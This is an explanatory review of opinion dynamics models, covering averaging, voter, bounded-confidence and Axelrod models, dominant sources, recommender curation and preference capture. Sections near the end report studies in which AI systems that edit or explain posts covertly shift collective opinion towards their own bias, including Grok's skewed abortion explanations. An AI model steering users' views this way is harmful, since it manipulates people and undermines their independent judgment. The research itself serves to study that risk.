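# Opinion dynamics models with algorithmic curation and dominant information sources

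## What opinion models contain

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change when they hear from one another, and how those changes add up across a group or a country. Researchers write a rule for how one simulated person responds to others, give many such people starting opinions, and use algebra or a computer to work out what opinions the population ends up with. The social psychologist John French published an early model of this kind in 1956, and physicists, economists and computer scientists have since built many more. Some models add a recommender algorithm that chooses what each person sees, or one powerful source that everyone hears, such as a state broadcaster, a platform or a widely used AI system.

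In some of these versions, the population comes to share the source's opinion, while in others it stays diverse, splits into opposed camps, or remains where the source pushed it even after the source stops pushing. Anyone who uses such models to represent culture in the argument that people could gradually lose influence over their societies has to choose among these versions, and the choice depends on a few assumptions that are fairly easy to state.

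### The parts

Each simulated person is an agent with an opinion, which models represent in different formats. An opinion can be one of two values, +1 or −1, as in a referendum; a number between 0 (full opposition) and 1 (full support); or a list of traits, such as political party, favourite music and religion. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, lists eight formats, including the 11-point scale used by the European Social Survey. The format affects whether agents can compromise. Agents at 0.2 and 0.6 can both move to 0.4, but there is no such midpoint when the opinion is a choice between two parties.

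A model also needs rules for who interacts with whom and when. In the simplest case, any agent can interact with any other. More often, agents are connected by a network whose links carry influence, sometimes in only one direction. Agents may interact in random pairs, or each may take in the opinions of all its contacts at once.

The influence rule is the formula for how an agent's opinion changes after exposure to another agent or a source. Models represent all other causes of opinion change as noise, such as a small random number added at each step or an occasional jump to a completely new opinion.

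### Four influence rules

Averaging is the oldest of the common rules. In the form associated with the statistician Morris DeGroot, agent i gives every agent j (itself included) a fixed weight wᵢⱼ, the weights add up to 1, and the next opinion is the weighted average:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Suppose an agent has an opinion of 0.2 and gives it a weight of 0.5. The agent gives a friend's opinion of 0.6 a weight of 0.3 and a colleague's opinion of 0.9 a weight of 0.2. Its next opinion is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.46.

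The voter model replaces averaging with copying. Opinions are +1 or −1, and at each step an agent picks one neighbour j at random and takes over that neighbour's opinion:

sᵢ(t+1) = sⱼ(t)

In the voter model, an agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. An agent at −1 with four equally weighted neighbours, three of them at +1, therefore switches with probability 3/4. The rule began as a model of species competing for territory. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) states that on almost any finite connected network, all agents end at +1 or all end at −1.

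Bounded confidence means that agents respond only to opinions within a distance ε of their own. It exists in two main versions, which two groups presented independently in 2000, as Lorenz (2007) recounts in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*. In the pairwise version of Guillaume Deffuant and his co-authors, two random agents meet. If their opinions differ by less than ε, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

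xᵢ ← xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ), xⱼ ← xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

With ε = 0.15 and μ = 0.2, agents at 0.40 and 0.50 move to 0.42 and 0.48. Agents at 0.40 and 0.70 differ by more than ε, so their opinions don't change.

In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), each agent moves to the unweighted average of its own opinion and all others within ε of it. Suppose four agents hold opinions of 0.20, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.80, again with ε = 0.15. The first agent averages 0.20, 0.30 and 0.34 and moves to 0.28. Under DeGroot's rule with equal weights, it would move to 0.41 because the average would include the agent at 0.80.

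That cut-off changes the end state. *The charm of independent voters* (2025) reports a run of the pairwise model with 1,000 agents, ε = 0.15 and μ = 0.2, in which randomly scattered opinions gather into three clusters with complete agreement inside each. The usual rule of thumb for the number of clusters is 1/(2ε), about 3.3 in this case. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) explains the rule by noting that clusters stop interacting once they are more than ε apart, but that alone would allow roughly twice as many clusters. Roughly speaking, the number is halved because each cluster, as it forms, absorbs the agents within about ε on either side. The speed μ mainly affects how long the process takes.

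The threshold rule suits actions better than shades of opinion: joining a protest, say, or installing an app. Agents start inactive (s = 0), apart from a few who have already acted (s = 1). An agent acts once the weighted share of its contacts who have acted reaches its personal threshold θᵢ:

sᵢ(t+1) = 1 if Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t) ≥ θᵢ

An agent with a threshold of θ = 0.4 and four equally weighted contacts does not act when one of them has acted (a share of 0.25), but does when a second has (0.50). In the linear threshold model, the standard network version, thresholds are random and agents who have acted do not revert.

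### Adding a dominant source

A dominant source is a single broadcaster, platform or AI system that reaches all the agents, and they have little or no influence on it. Modellers add such a source in three ways.

The simplest way to model a dominant source is to make one agent immovable. Under averaging, that agent gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. Starnini and colleagues note that researchers interpret such agents as charismatic leaders or media signals. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce a small example from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen in which four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, the third never moves, and the other three all give it weight. Under plain averaging, everyone must end at 75, because the agents are certain to agree and the third stays at 75. But Friedkin and Johnsen also included anchoring (α), the share of each update that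 pulls an agent back to its own initial opinion. That share was between 21 and 29 per cent for the three movable agents, and the group settled at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

Physics supplied another method, the external field (h), a constant push towards one opinion that acts on every agent. It comes from the Ising model of magnets, in which each atom points up or down, tends to line up with its neighbours and also feels any magnetic field from outside. Translated to opinions, and in suitable units, an agent that reconsiders picks +1 with probability

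P(sᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(β Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + h)))

where β is the strength of the pull from neighbours. If an agent's neighbours split evenly, their pulls cancel, and the agent picks +1 half the time. A field of h = 0.5 raises that to 73 per cent. If the neighbours lean towards −1 with a combined pull of −1, the same field raises the chance of +1 from 12 to 27 per cent, so most such agents still go with their neighbours.

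The remaining option gives the source a term of its own in the averaging formula. Write m for the source's position and λ for the source weight, the share of each update that comes from the source:

xᵢ(t+1) = α xᵢ(0) + λ m + (1 − α − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

If an agent's initial opinion was 0.3, its contacts' opinions now average 0.4, and a source's opinion is 1, the agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the three. With a weight of α = 0.2 on the initial opinion, λ = 0.1 on the source and the remaining 0.7 on the contacts, it is 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.44. Setting λ to zero gives Friedkin and Johnsen's rule.

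In a bounded-confidence model, an immovable agent has no direct influence on people whose opinions differ from its own by more than ε. A field or a separate source term influences people however much they disagree with it, unless the modeller adds a cut-off.

### Adding curation

Algorithmic curation is the selection of what each person sees by a system that learns from that person's past behaviour. In a model it changes the probability of exposure and leaves the influence rule alone. One simple form makes the chance that agent i sees item k fall with the distance between the agent's opinion xᵢ and the item's position yₖ:

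P(i sees k) ∝ e^(−γ|xᵢ − yₖ|)

With γ = 0, the feed selects items at random. With γ = 5, if the feed can show a user at 0.3 an item at either 0.4 or 0.8, it shows the nearer one 88 per cent of the time.

In real systems, clicks are easier to observe than opinions, so other versions count clicks. For example, the probability of seeing each kind of item can be proportional to one plus the user's past clicks on that kind. A user who has clicked three times on one kind and once on another then sees the first kind two times out of three, and one more click on it raises this to five times out of seven. Chance alone can drive this loop, even if the user had no preference to begin with.

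Curation and bounded confidence both limit the effect of distant views. An agent with bounded confidence sees a distant view and disregards it, while an agent with a curated feed may never see a view it might have accepted. Adding distant views to the feed could therefore influence the second agent but not the first.

How much curation changes opinions depends on the model's influence rule. If readers average the opinions they see with their own, a feed of opinions nearly identical to theirs hardly shifts them. Starnini and colleagues describe directional updating, in which any message on one side of neutral pushes the reader further in that direction. Under this rule, the same feed makes readers more extreme.

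### Names for the outcomes

Consensus is a final state in which all agents hold the same opinion. Fragmentation is a final state with several separate opinion groups, however far apart. Polarization occurs when the population moves into opposed groups that are further apart than at the start.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Shirzadi and colleagues use "polarization" for every end state other than consensus. Social psychologists use "group polarization" when a whole group drifts to one extreme, which may well be a consensus. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) distinguish clustering from "bi-polarization", which is close to the distinction above between fragmentation and polarization.

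Fragmentation and polarization are worth distinguishing because a population can fragment while becoming, by some measures, slightly less polarized. One measure that Starnini and colleagues discuss is the standard deviation of opinions, scaled so that consensus scores 0 and two equal camps at opposite ends score 1. Opinions spread evenly over the whole range score 0.58. If bounded confidence gathers those opinions into three equal clusters, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 of the way along the range, the score drops to 0.54.

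Preference capture is a final state in which the objective of a source or recommender determines people's opinions or preferences, and these differ from what they would otherwise be. The other three outcomes can be identified from the opinions alone, but identifying capture requires a comparison with the same population without the source. This comparison is easy to run in a simulation but very hard to observe in a real country.

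Uniform opinion is an unreliable sign that a broadcaster or recommender has captured a population. Suppose six agents start between 0.40 and 0.60 and would agree on 0.50 if they averaged only among themselves. If a broadcaster at 0.50 joins them and they agree on 0.50, they have converged on the broadcaster's position, but it has not captured them, because they would have reached 0.50 without it. A test for uniform opinion would wrongly count this as capture. Now suppose the broadcaster is replaced by a recommender that earns most from users at 0.20 and 0.80, and it moves three agents to each position. The population has polarized, but it is also captured, because every agent is where the recommender's objective puts it and none would have gone there unaided. The same test would miss this capture because the agents' opinions are not uniform.

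### Abelson's puzzle

The psychologist Robert Abelson found in 1964 that averaging leads to agreement under very broad conditions. But field studies of American communities kept finding residents divided into two camps. Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that those studies reported.

The mathematics behind the puzzle is simple. An average cannot lie outside the range of the opinions that go into it, so the highest opinion in the population never rises and the lowest never falls. As long as influence links everyone, directly or through others, the range keeps shrinking. Hegselmann and Krause state a sufficient condition: if any two agents always have some third agent to whom both give weight, consensus follows from every starting point. (The third may be one of the two.)

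Sparse contact does not prevent consensus. *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models* (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016) linked each of 100 agents only to those whose initial opinions were within 0.15 of its own, kept the links fixed, and still got consensus. Abelson had already shown that weakening influence between people who disagree strongly does not prevent consensus either, as long as some influence remains.

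Growing stubbornness may not stop an agent from coming to agree fully with another. Hegselmann and Krause work through a pair in which one agent never moves and the other gives it less and less weight. The second agent still ends up in full agreement with the first if the weight falls as 1/t, but gets only halfway if it falls as 1/t². Full agreement depends on whether the sum of the weights over all time is infinite.

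Disagreement lasts in these models only if something counteracts the averaging. One way is to split the network into parts that never communicate, though few societies look like that. Another is to anchor agents to their initial opinions. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, consensus is then possible only if the anchored agents agreed from the start. Bounded confidence also preserves clusters, but Flache and colleagues point out that opinions under it never leave their initial range, so it can explain why differences last but has trouble explaining how they grow. To explain growth, they use repulsion, in which people whose opinions are too far apart push each other further away, though whether real people do this is disputed.

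Another answer replaces the numerical scale with distinct traits. The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave each agent a list of such traits and let agents interact more with those who shared more of them, and separate cultures survived. *What sustains cultural diversity and what undermines it* objects that groups almost certainly differ in some trait that comes in degrees, such as how much they like jazz, and that adding such traits to the model brings back uniformity.

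Bounded confidence, the most popular explanation for lasting opinion clusters, assumes that agents ignore opinions too far from their own. This explanation is fragile. When Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues let agents take a too-distant opinion into account with a probability of 0.001, the separate clusters eventually merged into one. Stable clusters returned when each agent also had a 10 per cent chance per step of jumping to a random opinion, but at 50 per cent opinions scattered and the clusters disappeared. The researchers suggest that such jumps could represent outside influences on people's opinions. A dominant source is also an outside influence, but it pushes everyone in the same direction, so it doesn't supply the random variation that maintained the clusters.

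## The view that everyone ends up agreeing with the dominant source

If people simply average what they hear, and a constant share of it comes from a source with a fixed position, everyone ends up at that source's position. The size of that share affects how long agreement takes, but not the position people reach.

### Why a small source weight is enough

Take the averaging rule with a source at position m and no anchoring. The source has weight λ, and each agent's contacts share the remaining 1 − λ:

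xᵢ(t+1) = λ m + (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1, so subtracting m from both sides gives

xᵢ(t+1) − m = (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ(t) − m)

Each agent's new gap to the source is the average gap of its contacts, shrunk by the factor 1 − λ. If all agents have equal influence on one another, talk among them leaves the population mean x̄ where it was, and only the source moves it:

x̄(t) − m = (1 − λ)ᵗ (x̄(0) − m)

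With λ = 0.02, the gap between the population's mean opinion and the source halves in about 34 steps and falls to 1 per cent of its original size in about 228. A population with a mean of 0.3 and a source at 0.9 reaches 0.6 after 34 steps and 0.75 after 68. Unequal influence changes how opinions move along the way, but they still converge on the source, because the largest gap between any individual and the source is multiplied by at most 1 − λ at every step.

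The final state does not depend on the initial opinions. Without the source, the same agents would have agreed on some average of their own views, so this state also meets the definition of preference capture unless that average equals m.

This view is weakest on how long agreement takes. With λ = 0.001, the gap takes 693 steps to halve, but the formula doesn't specify how long a step is. The gap would halve in just under two years if a step is a day and in 693 years if a step is a year, and few sources keep one position for centuries. The result also assumes that nothing else steadily pushes opinions in another direction, and most objections to convergence come from relaxing that assumption.

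### Zealots

Copying leads to the same end state as averaging. In the voter model, agents adopt the opinion of a random neighbour, and physicists call an agent who never changes opinion a "zealot". *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) solves the case in which anyone can copy anyone. Suppose a share z of the population are zealots for +1 and none are zealots for −1. Ordinary agents convert one another equally often in both directions, so on average only copying from zealots changes the balance of opinion. The share of agents still at −1 then falls as e^(−zt), where t is the number of rounds and each agent updates once per round on average. With 2 per cent zealots, that share halves in about 35 rounds, almost the same as for a source weight of 0.02.

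A second group of zealots ends the unanimity. With Z₊ zealots on one side and Z₋ on the other, the long-run average share of the population at +1 is

Z₊ / (Z₊ + Z₋)

The number of ordinary agents does not appear in this formula. In simulations with 1,000 agents, 120 zealots against 60 held two thirds of the population on average, and 162 against 18 held 90 per cent. With equal numbers of zealots on both sides, the split fluctuates around one half, and the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of zealots, however large the population. A handful of committed opponents is enough to prevent consensus even among millions. Mobilia and colleagues were partly trying to explain why elections never end in unanimity. In the American presidential elections they considered, from 1876 to 2004, the winner's share of the vote never exceeded 61.05 per cent. Their model can produce similar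 fluctuations, but this is a weak test because many other models could too.

Distance can also limit a zealot's influence. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia placed one zealot, an agent with a standing tendency to switch to +1, on an infinite grid where agents copy only their immediate neighbours. On a line or a flat grid, everyone eventually sides with the zealot. This happens extremely slowly on the flat grid, where the remaining gap to full agreement shrinks as 1/ln t, so the gap at 1,000 units of time doesn't halve until a million. In three dimensions, the zealot's influence fades with distance. In one of his worked cases, which starts from an even split, an agent three steps from the zealot along one axis and one step along another ends up at +1 only about 52 per cent of the time.

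This is because each opinion can be traced back through a chain of copying that wanders through the grid at random. In one or two dimensions, this random walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three it may never do so. On a finite connected network, the walk always reaches the zealot, and if everyone hears a broadcaster directly, it can reach the broadcaster in one step from anyone. Mobilia's limit therefore matters mostly for sources that rely on word of mouth.

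### What anchoring changes

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, anchoring (α) gives every agent a little of a zealot's resistance. If α and λ are the same for everyone and all agents are equally influential, the mean stops moving when

x̄* = α x̄(0) + λ m + (1 − α − λ) x̄*

Solving for x̄* gives

x̄* = (α x̄(0) + λ m) / (α + λ)

The source moves the mean a fraction λ/(α + λ) of the way toward its own opinion. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, that fraction is one sixth, so the population that started at 0.3 with a source at 0.9 now stops at 0.4. This is the same formula as for zealots, with people's own initial opinions as the second committed side. The fraction does not depend on the weight that agents give one another.

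| Anchoring α | How far a source with λ = 0.02 moves the mean | Steps to cover half of that movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 33 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 2 |

So the claim that any λ suffices is true only if α is zero, and nearly true only if α is far smaller than λ. In Friedkin and Johnsen's four-person example, α was between 0.21 and 0.29 for the three people who could move, which is near the bottom row. Strong anchoring also makes opinions stop moving sooner, so an observer who saw them shift quickly and then stop could mistake the early speed for the start of a move to full agreement with the source.

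It is less obvious how anchoring should depend on how many friends a person has. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies two opposed media outlets, but its equations also cover a single one. Each user gives their own initial opinion a weight of 1, and the outlet's weight is proportional to the combined weight of that opinion and the user's friends. If each friend also has a weight of 1, the outlet's weight is 2 per cent of the combined weight, and everyone has nine friends, the outlet moves the mean one sixth of the way, as above. If everyone has 99 friends instead, it moves the mean two thirds of the way, because a user's initial opinion is then only one of a hundred with equal weight. Sociable populations are therefore easier for the outlet to sway in this version, but only because the formula makes people with more friends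 hold less firmly to their initial views.

Out and colleagues also prove that an outlet that never adapts is far more powerful than one that updates its opinion as users do. When influence between each pair is equal in both directions, the sum of everyone's final opinions equals the sum of their initial ones. An adapting outlet can therefore raise its users' total only by as much as its own opinion falls, which is at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 users, the mean shifts by at most 0.001, so convergence on a source requires one that doesn't update its opinion.

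The fixed resting point is an idealization. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (Theologis, Gionis and colleagues, 2026) models users who post and read only some of the time, and their opinions oscillate indefinitely. The expected opinions still follow an anchored averaging rule, so the resting point in this model is better understood as a long-run average.

Defenders of convergence can reasonably reply that the anchor, people's initial opinions, may not stay fixed. Suppose each new generation starts from the mean opinion at which the previous one settled, while the source keeps its position. The remaining gap between mean opinion and the source is then multiplied by α/(α + λ) per generation, or five sixths with the numbers above. It halves in about four generations, so anchoring only delays convergence. This argument fails if children also draw on something the source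 cannot move, such as a religious text or direct experience. But a drifting anchor could matter sooner than that if software sets it. In one recent model of this kind, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats an AI model as an outside agent that pulls each user towards a target, which tracks the user's past.

### A platform that predicts opinions

A platform can produce consensus even when it has no position of its own. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, study a platform that only tries to predict what each person thinks. The process runs in rounds:

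1. The platform predicts each person's opinion and shows content to match. The person enters the round with a mixture of their innate opinion (weight 1 − b) and the prediction (weight b).
2. People influence one another by Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, with that mixture as the anchor.
3. The platform retrains on the opinions that people now express, and the next round begins.

The effect appears even with two people. Their innate opinions are 0.2 and 0.8, and each gives equal weight to their anchor and to the other person. Without a platform, they settle at 0.40 and 0.60. If b = 0.5 and the platform predicts perfectly, its second-round predictions of 0.40 and 0.60 move the anchors to 0.30 and 0.70, and conversation brings the two people to about 0.43 and 0.57. Further rounds take them to 0.44 and 0.56. With b = 0.9, they end within 0.03 of each other.

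The predictions have this effect because they record opinions after conversation has brought them closer together. When the platform feeds the predictions back, some of that agreement carries over into the next round's anchors.

The main theorem is that all opinions approach a single value as b approaches 1, whatever the innate opinions were, if the network is connected, everyone gives some weight to both their contacts and their anchor, and predictions are perfect. A companion result is that when everyone has the same number of contacts and the same susceptibilities, raising b reduces the variance of opinions but leaves their mean unchanged, so the population as a whole does not move towards anyone's target.

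The theorem is less surprising than it first looks, because at b = 1 people start each round from their last expressed opinion, with no tie to their innate one. The remaining "stubbornness" only slows how quickly their opinions change within a round. Over many rounds the process is plain averaging, which leads to consensus. Intermediate values of b are more informative, and at those values disagreement shrinks but persists.

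The simulations use platform weights near the end of the range that favours agreement. Wu and colleagues took a connected group of 2,163 members of the social network Pokec and inferred their attitudes to smoking from their profiles. They drew each person's platform weight from a distribution centred on 0.9. After 30 rounds of retraining, the variance was close to zero with perfect prediction and with three cruder methods. The profiles and friendships are real, but the 0.9 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

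Prediction also connects people who never meet. If the platform lacks data on someone and predicts their opinion by averaging the opinions it does observe, a change in one observed person's opinion reaches the unobserved person, even if they ignore all their friends. *How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who views five products and buys a laptop. The platform then recommends that laptop to someone on the other side of the world who views the same five products.

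The same loop can amplify deliberate steering. Suppose the two people now both have innate opinions of 0, and the platform always predicts 1 for the first, who has b = 0.5. If the second person ignores the platform, conversation alone brings their opinion to 0.17. If the second person also has b = 0.5 and gets perfectly accurate predictions, their opinion ends at 0.25, because each prediction preserves the influence of the last conversation. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, in fully connected networks, a false prediction for one person shifts the mean opinion further when other people rely more on accurate predictions.

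Some personalizing platforms do not make users' opinions more alike. In *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022), the platform recommends either a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet depending on the user's current opinion, and the outlets' influence counteracts that of friends. Wu's platform has no outlets with fixed positions to recommend.

### An AI system that rewrites posts

An AI system that edits other people's messages is closer to a conventional dominant source. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, start from features such as the "improve my post" button that LinkedIn used to offer. In their model, a user with opinion x posts a text, the AI system edits it, and readers perceive the opinion

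y = (1 − p) x + p ν

where ν is the position that the system leaves unchanged and p is the strength of its pull towards that position. Readers then combine what they perceive with their own initial opinions. Putting y into Friedkin and Johnsen's rule gives

xᵢ(t+1) = α xᵢ(0) + (1 − α) p ν + (1 − α)(1 − p) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

This is the single-source formula with m = ν and λ = (1 − α)p. The system posts nothing itself, but it acts on everyone as what the researchers call an "invisible neighbor".

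Small edits can add up to a large shift. With α = 0.1, a system that moves each post 2.2 per cent of the way towards ν has a source weight of 0.02, and the mean again moves one sixth of the way. That is 7.5 times the effect of one round of editing. In general, if everyone is equally anchored and equally influential, the multiplier is

(1 − α) / (α + (1 − α) p)

and for weak edits it exceeds 1 whenever α is a little below one half. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing behaviour estimated from a real language model. When 60 per cent of users had their posts edited, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

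Without anchoring, even a slight bias eventually determines the opinion everyone holds. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports something close to this in simulations of language-model agents. With stubbornness set near zero, agents whose initial opinions averaged 0.50 should have agreed on about 0.50. Agents using two of the four models tested came close, agreeing on 0.50 and 0.44. Agents using the other two agreed on 0.15 and 0.01, because those models misread messages in a consistent direction and the errors compounded. People may well be more stubborn than these agents.

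The model of edited posts makes strong assumptions. On any given topic, the system's bias ν is the same for all users and stays fixed as public opinion changes. Users accept every edit to their posts, and readers take the edited text as the writer's real view. If different systems had different biases, or if people rejected edits that misrepresented them, the system's pull on opinion would be weaker.

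There is some evidence that language models share a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models from five families draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. On most topics, the edits shifted the opinions expressed in the posts in a consistent direction, which was largely similar across families. If that holds up, several competing AI systems could influence opinion as if they were one source. But trained classifiers scored the posts and no human readers took part, so the experiment measured bias in the texts, not their effect on people.

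A model's stated opinion predicts ν poorly. The correlation between models' stated opinions and the bias in their edits was only 0.41, and on atheism the two were in opposite directions.

A company can also change the bias. The researchers reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the language model Grok, and applied it to 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations backed pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed one of X's four guidelines, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

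## The view that a strong broadcaster leaves or creates diversity

In the models that end in agreement with a dominant source, the source influences everyone, however much they disagree with it. Other models assume that people ignore a source that differs too much from them. In some of these, a strong source leaves a population more divided than a weak one and can split a population that would have agreed without it.

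### Axelrod's model of culture

The best-known example builds on the trait model that Axelrod (1997) used to explain lasting cultural differences. Each agent occupies one square of a grid and interacts only with its four neighbours. Its culture is a list of F features, such as language or taste in art, and each feature takes one of q possible traits. All traits are random at the start, and the model then repeats three steps:

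1. Pick an agent and one of its neighbours at random.
2. Count the features on which the two have the same trait and divide by F. This is their similarity.
3. With a probability equal to their similarity, the agent copies one trait on which they differ. Otherwise nothing happens.

Suppose F = 5, the agent's traits are 1-4-2-2-5 and its neighbour's are 1-4-3-2-1. They agree on three of the five features, so the agent copies a trait with probability 3/5. If it copies the last one, it becomes 1-4-2-2-1, and the probability is 4/5 the next time they meet. But two neighbours with no traits in common have a similarity of zero, so neither can influence the other directly.

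*Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves that the process always ends in a frozen state, in which any two neighbours are either identical or different on every feature. Axelrod called an end state with several cultures "global polarization", but it fits the definition of fragmentation better because the model has no scale on which groups could move apart.

With F = 10, a large grid ends in one culture if q is below about 55 and in many if it is above. A higher q means more possible traits per feature, so fewer neighbours have anything in common at the start. Two random agents differ on every feature with probability (1 − 1/q)^F, which is 11 per cent for q = 5, 75 per cent for q = 35 and 83 per cent for q = 55. At q = 35, nearly a third of agents start with no neighbour they can interact with, and at q = 55 nearly half do. Such an agent can still start interacting later if a neighbour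 picks up a trait that the agent already has. Below the transition, this happens often enough for one culture to take over the grid, while above it the regions freeze first.

Wider contact makes diversity harder to sustain. In *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model*, Stivala and Keeler (2016) let agents interact with others further away on the grid and found that diversity then required a higher q, the number of possible values for each cultural feature. Diversity doesn't survive if everyone can interact with everyone.

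### A message that divides

*Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* (González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci, 2005) added a mass media message to this model, in the form of a fixed list of F traits. Each time the model picks an agent, the agent attends to the message with probability B and to a neighbour otherwise. The same similarity rule applies to both.

The simulations used 2,500 agents, F = 10 and q = 35, settings at which the population reaches a single culture without any message. With a weak message that took up one interaction in 200 (B = 0.005), everyone ended up with the message's culture. Above B ≈ 0.05, several cultures survived, and their number grew as the message got stronger. This threshold fell as q rose and reached zero at about q = 54.

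González-Avella and his co-authors attributed this to how quickly a strong message converts agents. Agents who have something in common with the message soon become exact copies of it. They then can't influence anyone who has nothing in common with the message, so they can't help it spread to those agents. Under a weak message, agents stay partly converted for longer. They still share other traits with their neighbours, so they can pass on the message's traits.

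The threshold depended on the size of the simulated population. Peres and Fontanari (2009), in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, used F = 5, q = 5 and grids of up to 9 million agents, whereas earlier simulations had used a few thousand. On small grids, the threshold strength seemed to be about 0.03. But at a strength of 0.01, the trend towards a single culture held only on grids of up to 600 agents a side and had reversed on grids of more than 1,000 a side. Peres and Fontanari concluded that even the weakest message prevents complete uniformity in a large enough population.

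The fitted formula for weak messages gives 260 B^4.38 separate regions per agent. At B = 0.01, that is roughly one region for every two million agents, so small grids would be expected to look uniform.

They had no explanation for the effect at that point, but their later paper, *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (2011), gives a simple one. A share (1 − 1/q)^F of agents starts with nothing in common with the message, by the same arithmetic as for two random agents. With F = 5 and q = 5, that share is 33 per cent. If agents heard only the message, it would convert the other 67 per cent and never affect this third. Only neighbours can change that, by giving these agents a first trait in common with the message. Full agreement therefore depends on interaction between neighbours, and a stronger message makes that interaction less frequent.

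The same simulations show how little diversity there may be. In every run, the message's culture formed the largest region and covered more than half of the grid, while the other regions averaged about three agents each. According to the fitted curve, only about 0.2 per cent of agents are outside the largest region at B = 0.05. Counting the cultures on a large grid would therefore overstate its diversity, because nearly all the agents share the message's culture.

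That majority depends on the settings, however. With F = 10 and q = 35, as in the 2005 simulations, 75 per cent of agents start with nothing in common with the message, so if agents heard only the message, just a quarter would follow it. With q = 5, by contrast, raising the number of features from 5 to 20 cuts the share of agents that the message cannot reach directly from 33 per cent to 1 per cent. Real people differ in far more than five respects, and their traits are not independent random draws, so we can't use the formula to estimate how many people a real broadcaster fails to reach.

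A message fails to unify a population that would have stayed diverse without it. Peres and Fontanari (2012), in *Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics*, studied this case with two cultural features (F = 2) and eight possible traits for each (q = 8). There were 0.43 regions per agent without a message. A very weak message lowered this to 0.36, because it could still change some agents whom their neighbours no longer influenced. A very strong message raised it to 0.53.

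### A message that can influence everyone

The opposite result needs only a small change to the rule. Mazzitello, Candia and Dossetti, in *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift*, made the chance that the message influences an agent

(number of shared traits + 1) / (F + 1)

With F = 10, an agent who has nothing in common with the message now copies one of its traits with probability 1/11 instead of zero. Without noise, the population can then freeze only when everyone matches the message, because any agent who doesn't match it can still copy another of its traits.

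Mazzitello and her co-authors also added noise by occasionally replacing one of an agent's traits with a random one. At a noise rate of 0.001, the population fragmented when the message was weak and mostly adopted the message's culture when it was strong. A stronger message also maintained this common culture at higher noise levels.

The model was compared with a campaign in Brazil that promoted vasectomy through television, radio, flyers and an electronic billboard. Monthly operations at a large clinic in São Paulo rose steeply during the campaign and declined afterwards. In the model, the largest region also grew while the message was on and shrank when it was off.

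This is weak evidence for the model. The researchers say they set the parameters and scales arbitrarily, with 500 model steps to a month and the highest monthly number of operations set to 1. The model's curve tracks the share of a population with one culture, but the scaling hides how few men may have responded to the clinic. Its curve would look the same if one man in ten thousand had come. The researchers did not fit the 2005 rule to the same data, and almost any model in which a push has a temporary effect would produce a rise and a fall.

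In *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field* (2008), Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez examined whether a message that everyone hears can also unite people against it. As in Mazzitello's model, the message can influence every agent. Each agent has a level of trust C in the message. An agent about to copy one of the message's traits, even from a neighbour, does so with probability C, and an agent about to give one up for a different trait does so with probability 1 − C.

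Rodríguez and his co-authors simulated 900 agents with F = 4. A trust level of 0.15 led to a single culture at every q they tried, including values at which the population would have been diverse without the message. But that culture had no trait in common with the message, a result they called "negative publicity". The population began to line up with the message only when trust reached about 0.40.

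Much of this result follows directly from the rule. At C = 0.15, conversation removes the message's traits almost six times as readily as it spreads them, so agents have to recognise and reject those traits even when they come from other agents. The simulation adds the finding that a distrusted message can still reduce diversity. This is probably because the message's traits briefly give incompatible neighbours something in common, which lets them interact before they drop those traits again.

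Rodríguez and colleagues also objected that, in the earlier models, a strong message crowds out conversation between neighbours. This matters less than it seems, because the end state depends on the ratio of messages to conversations. A broadcaster that sends more messages without reducing conversation has the same effect as one that crowds it out.

### The same effect on an opinion scale

Bounded confidence can also make a strong source less effective. With ε = 0.2, a source at 1 influences only agents above 0.8, about a fifth of a population spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rest can follow only if other agents first draw them upwards. The agents just above 0.8 are best placed to do this, but the source pulls them away from the rest.

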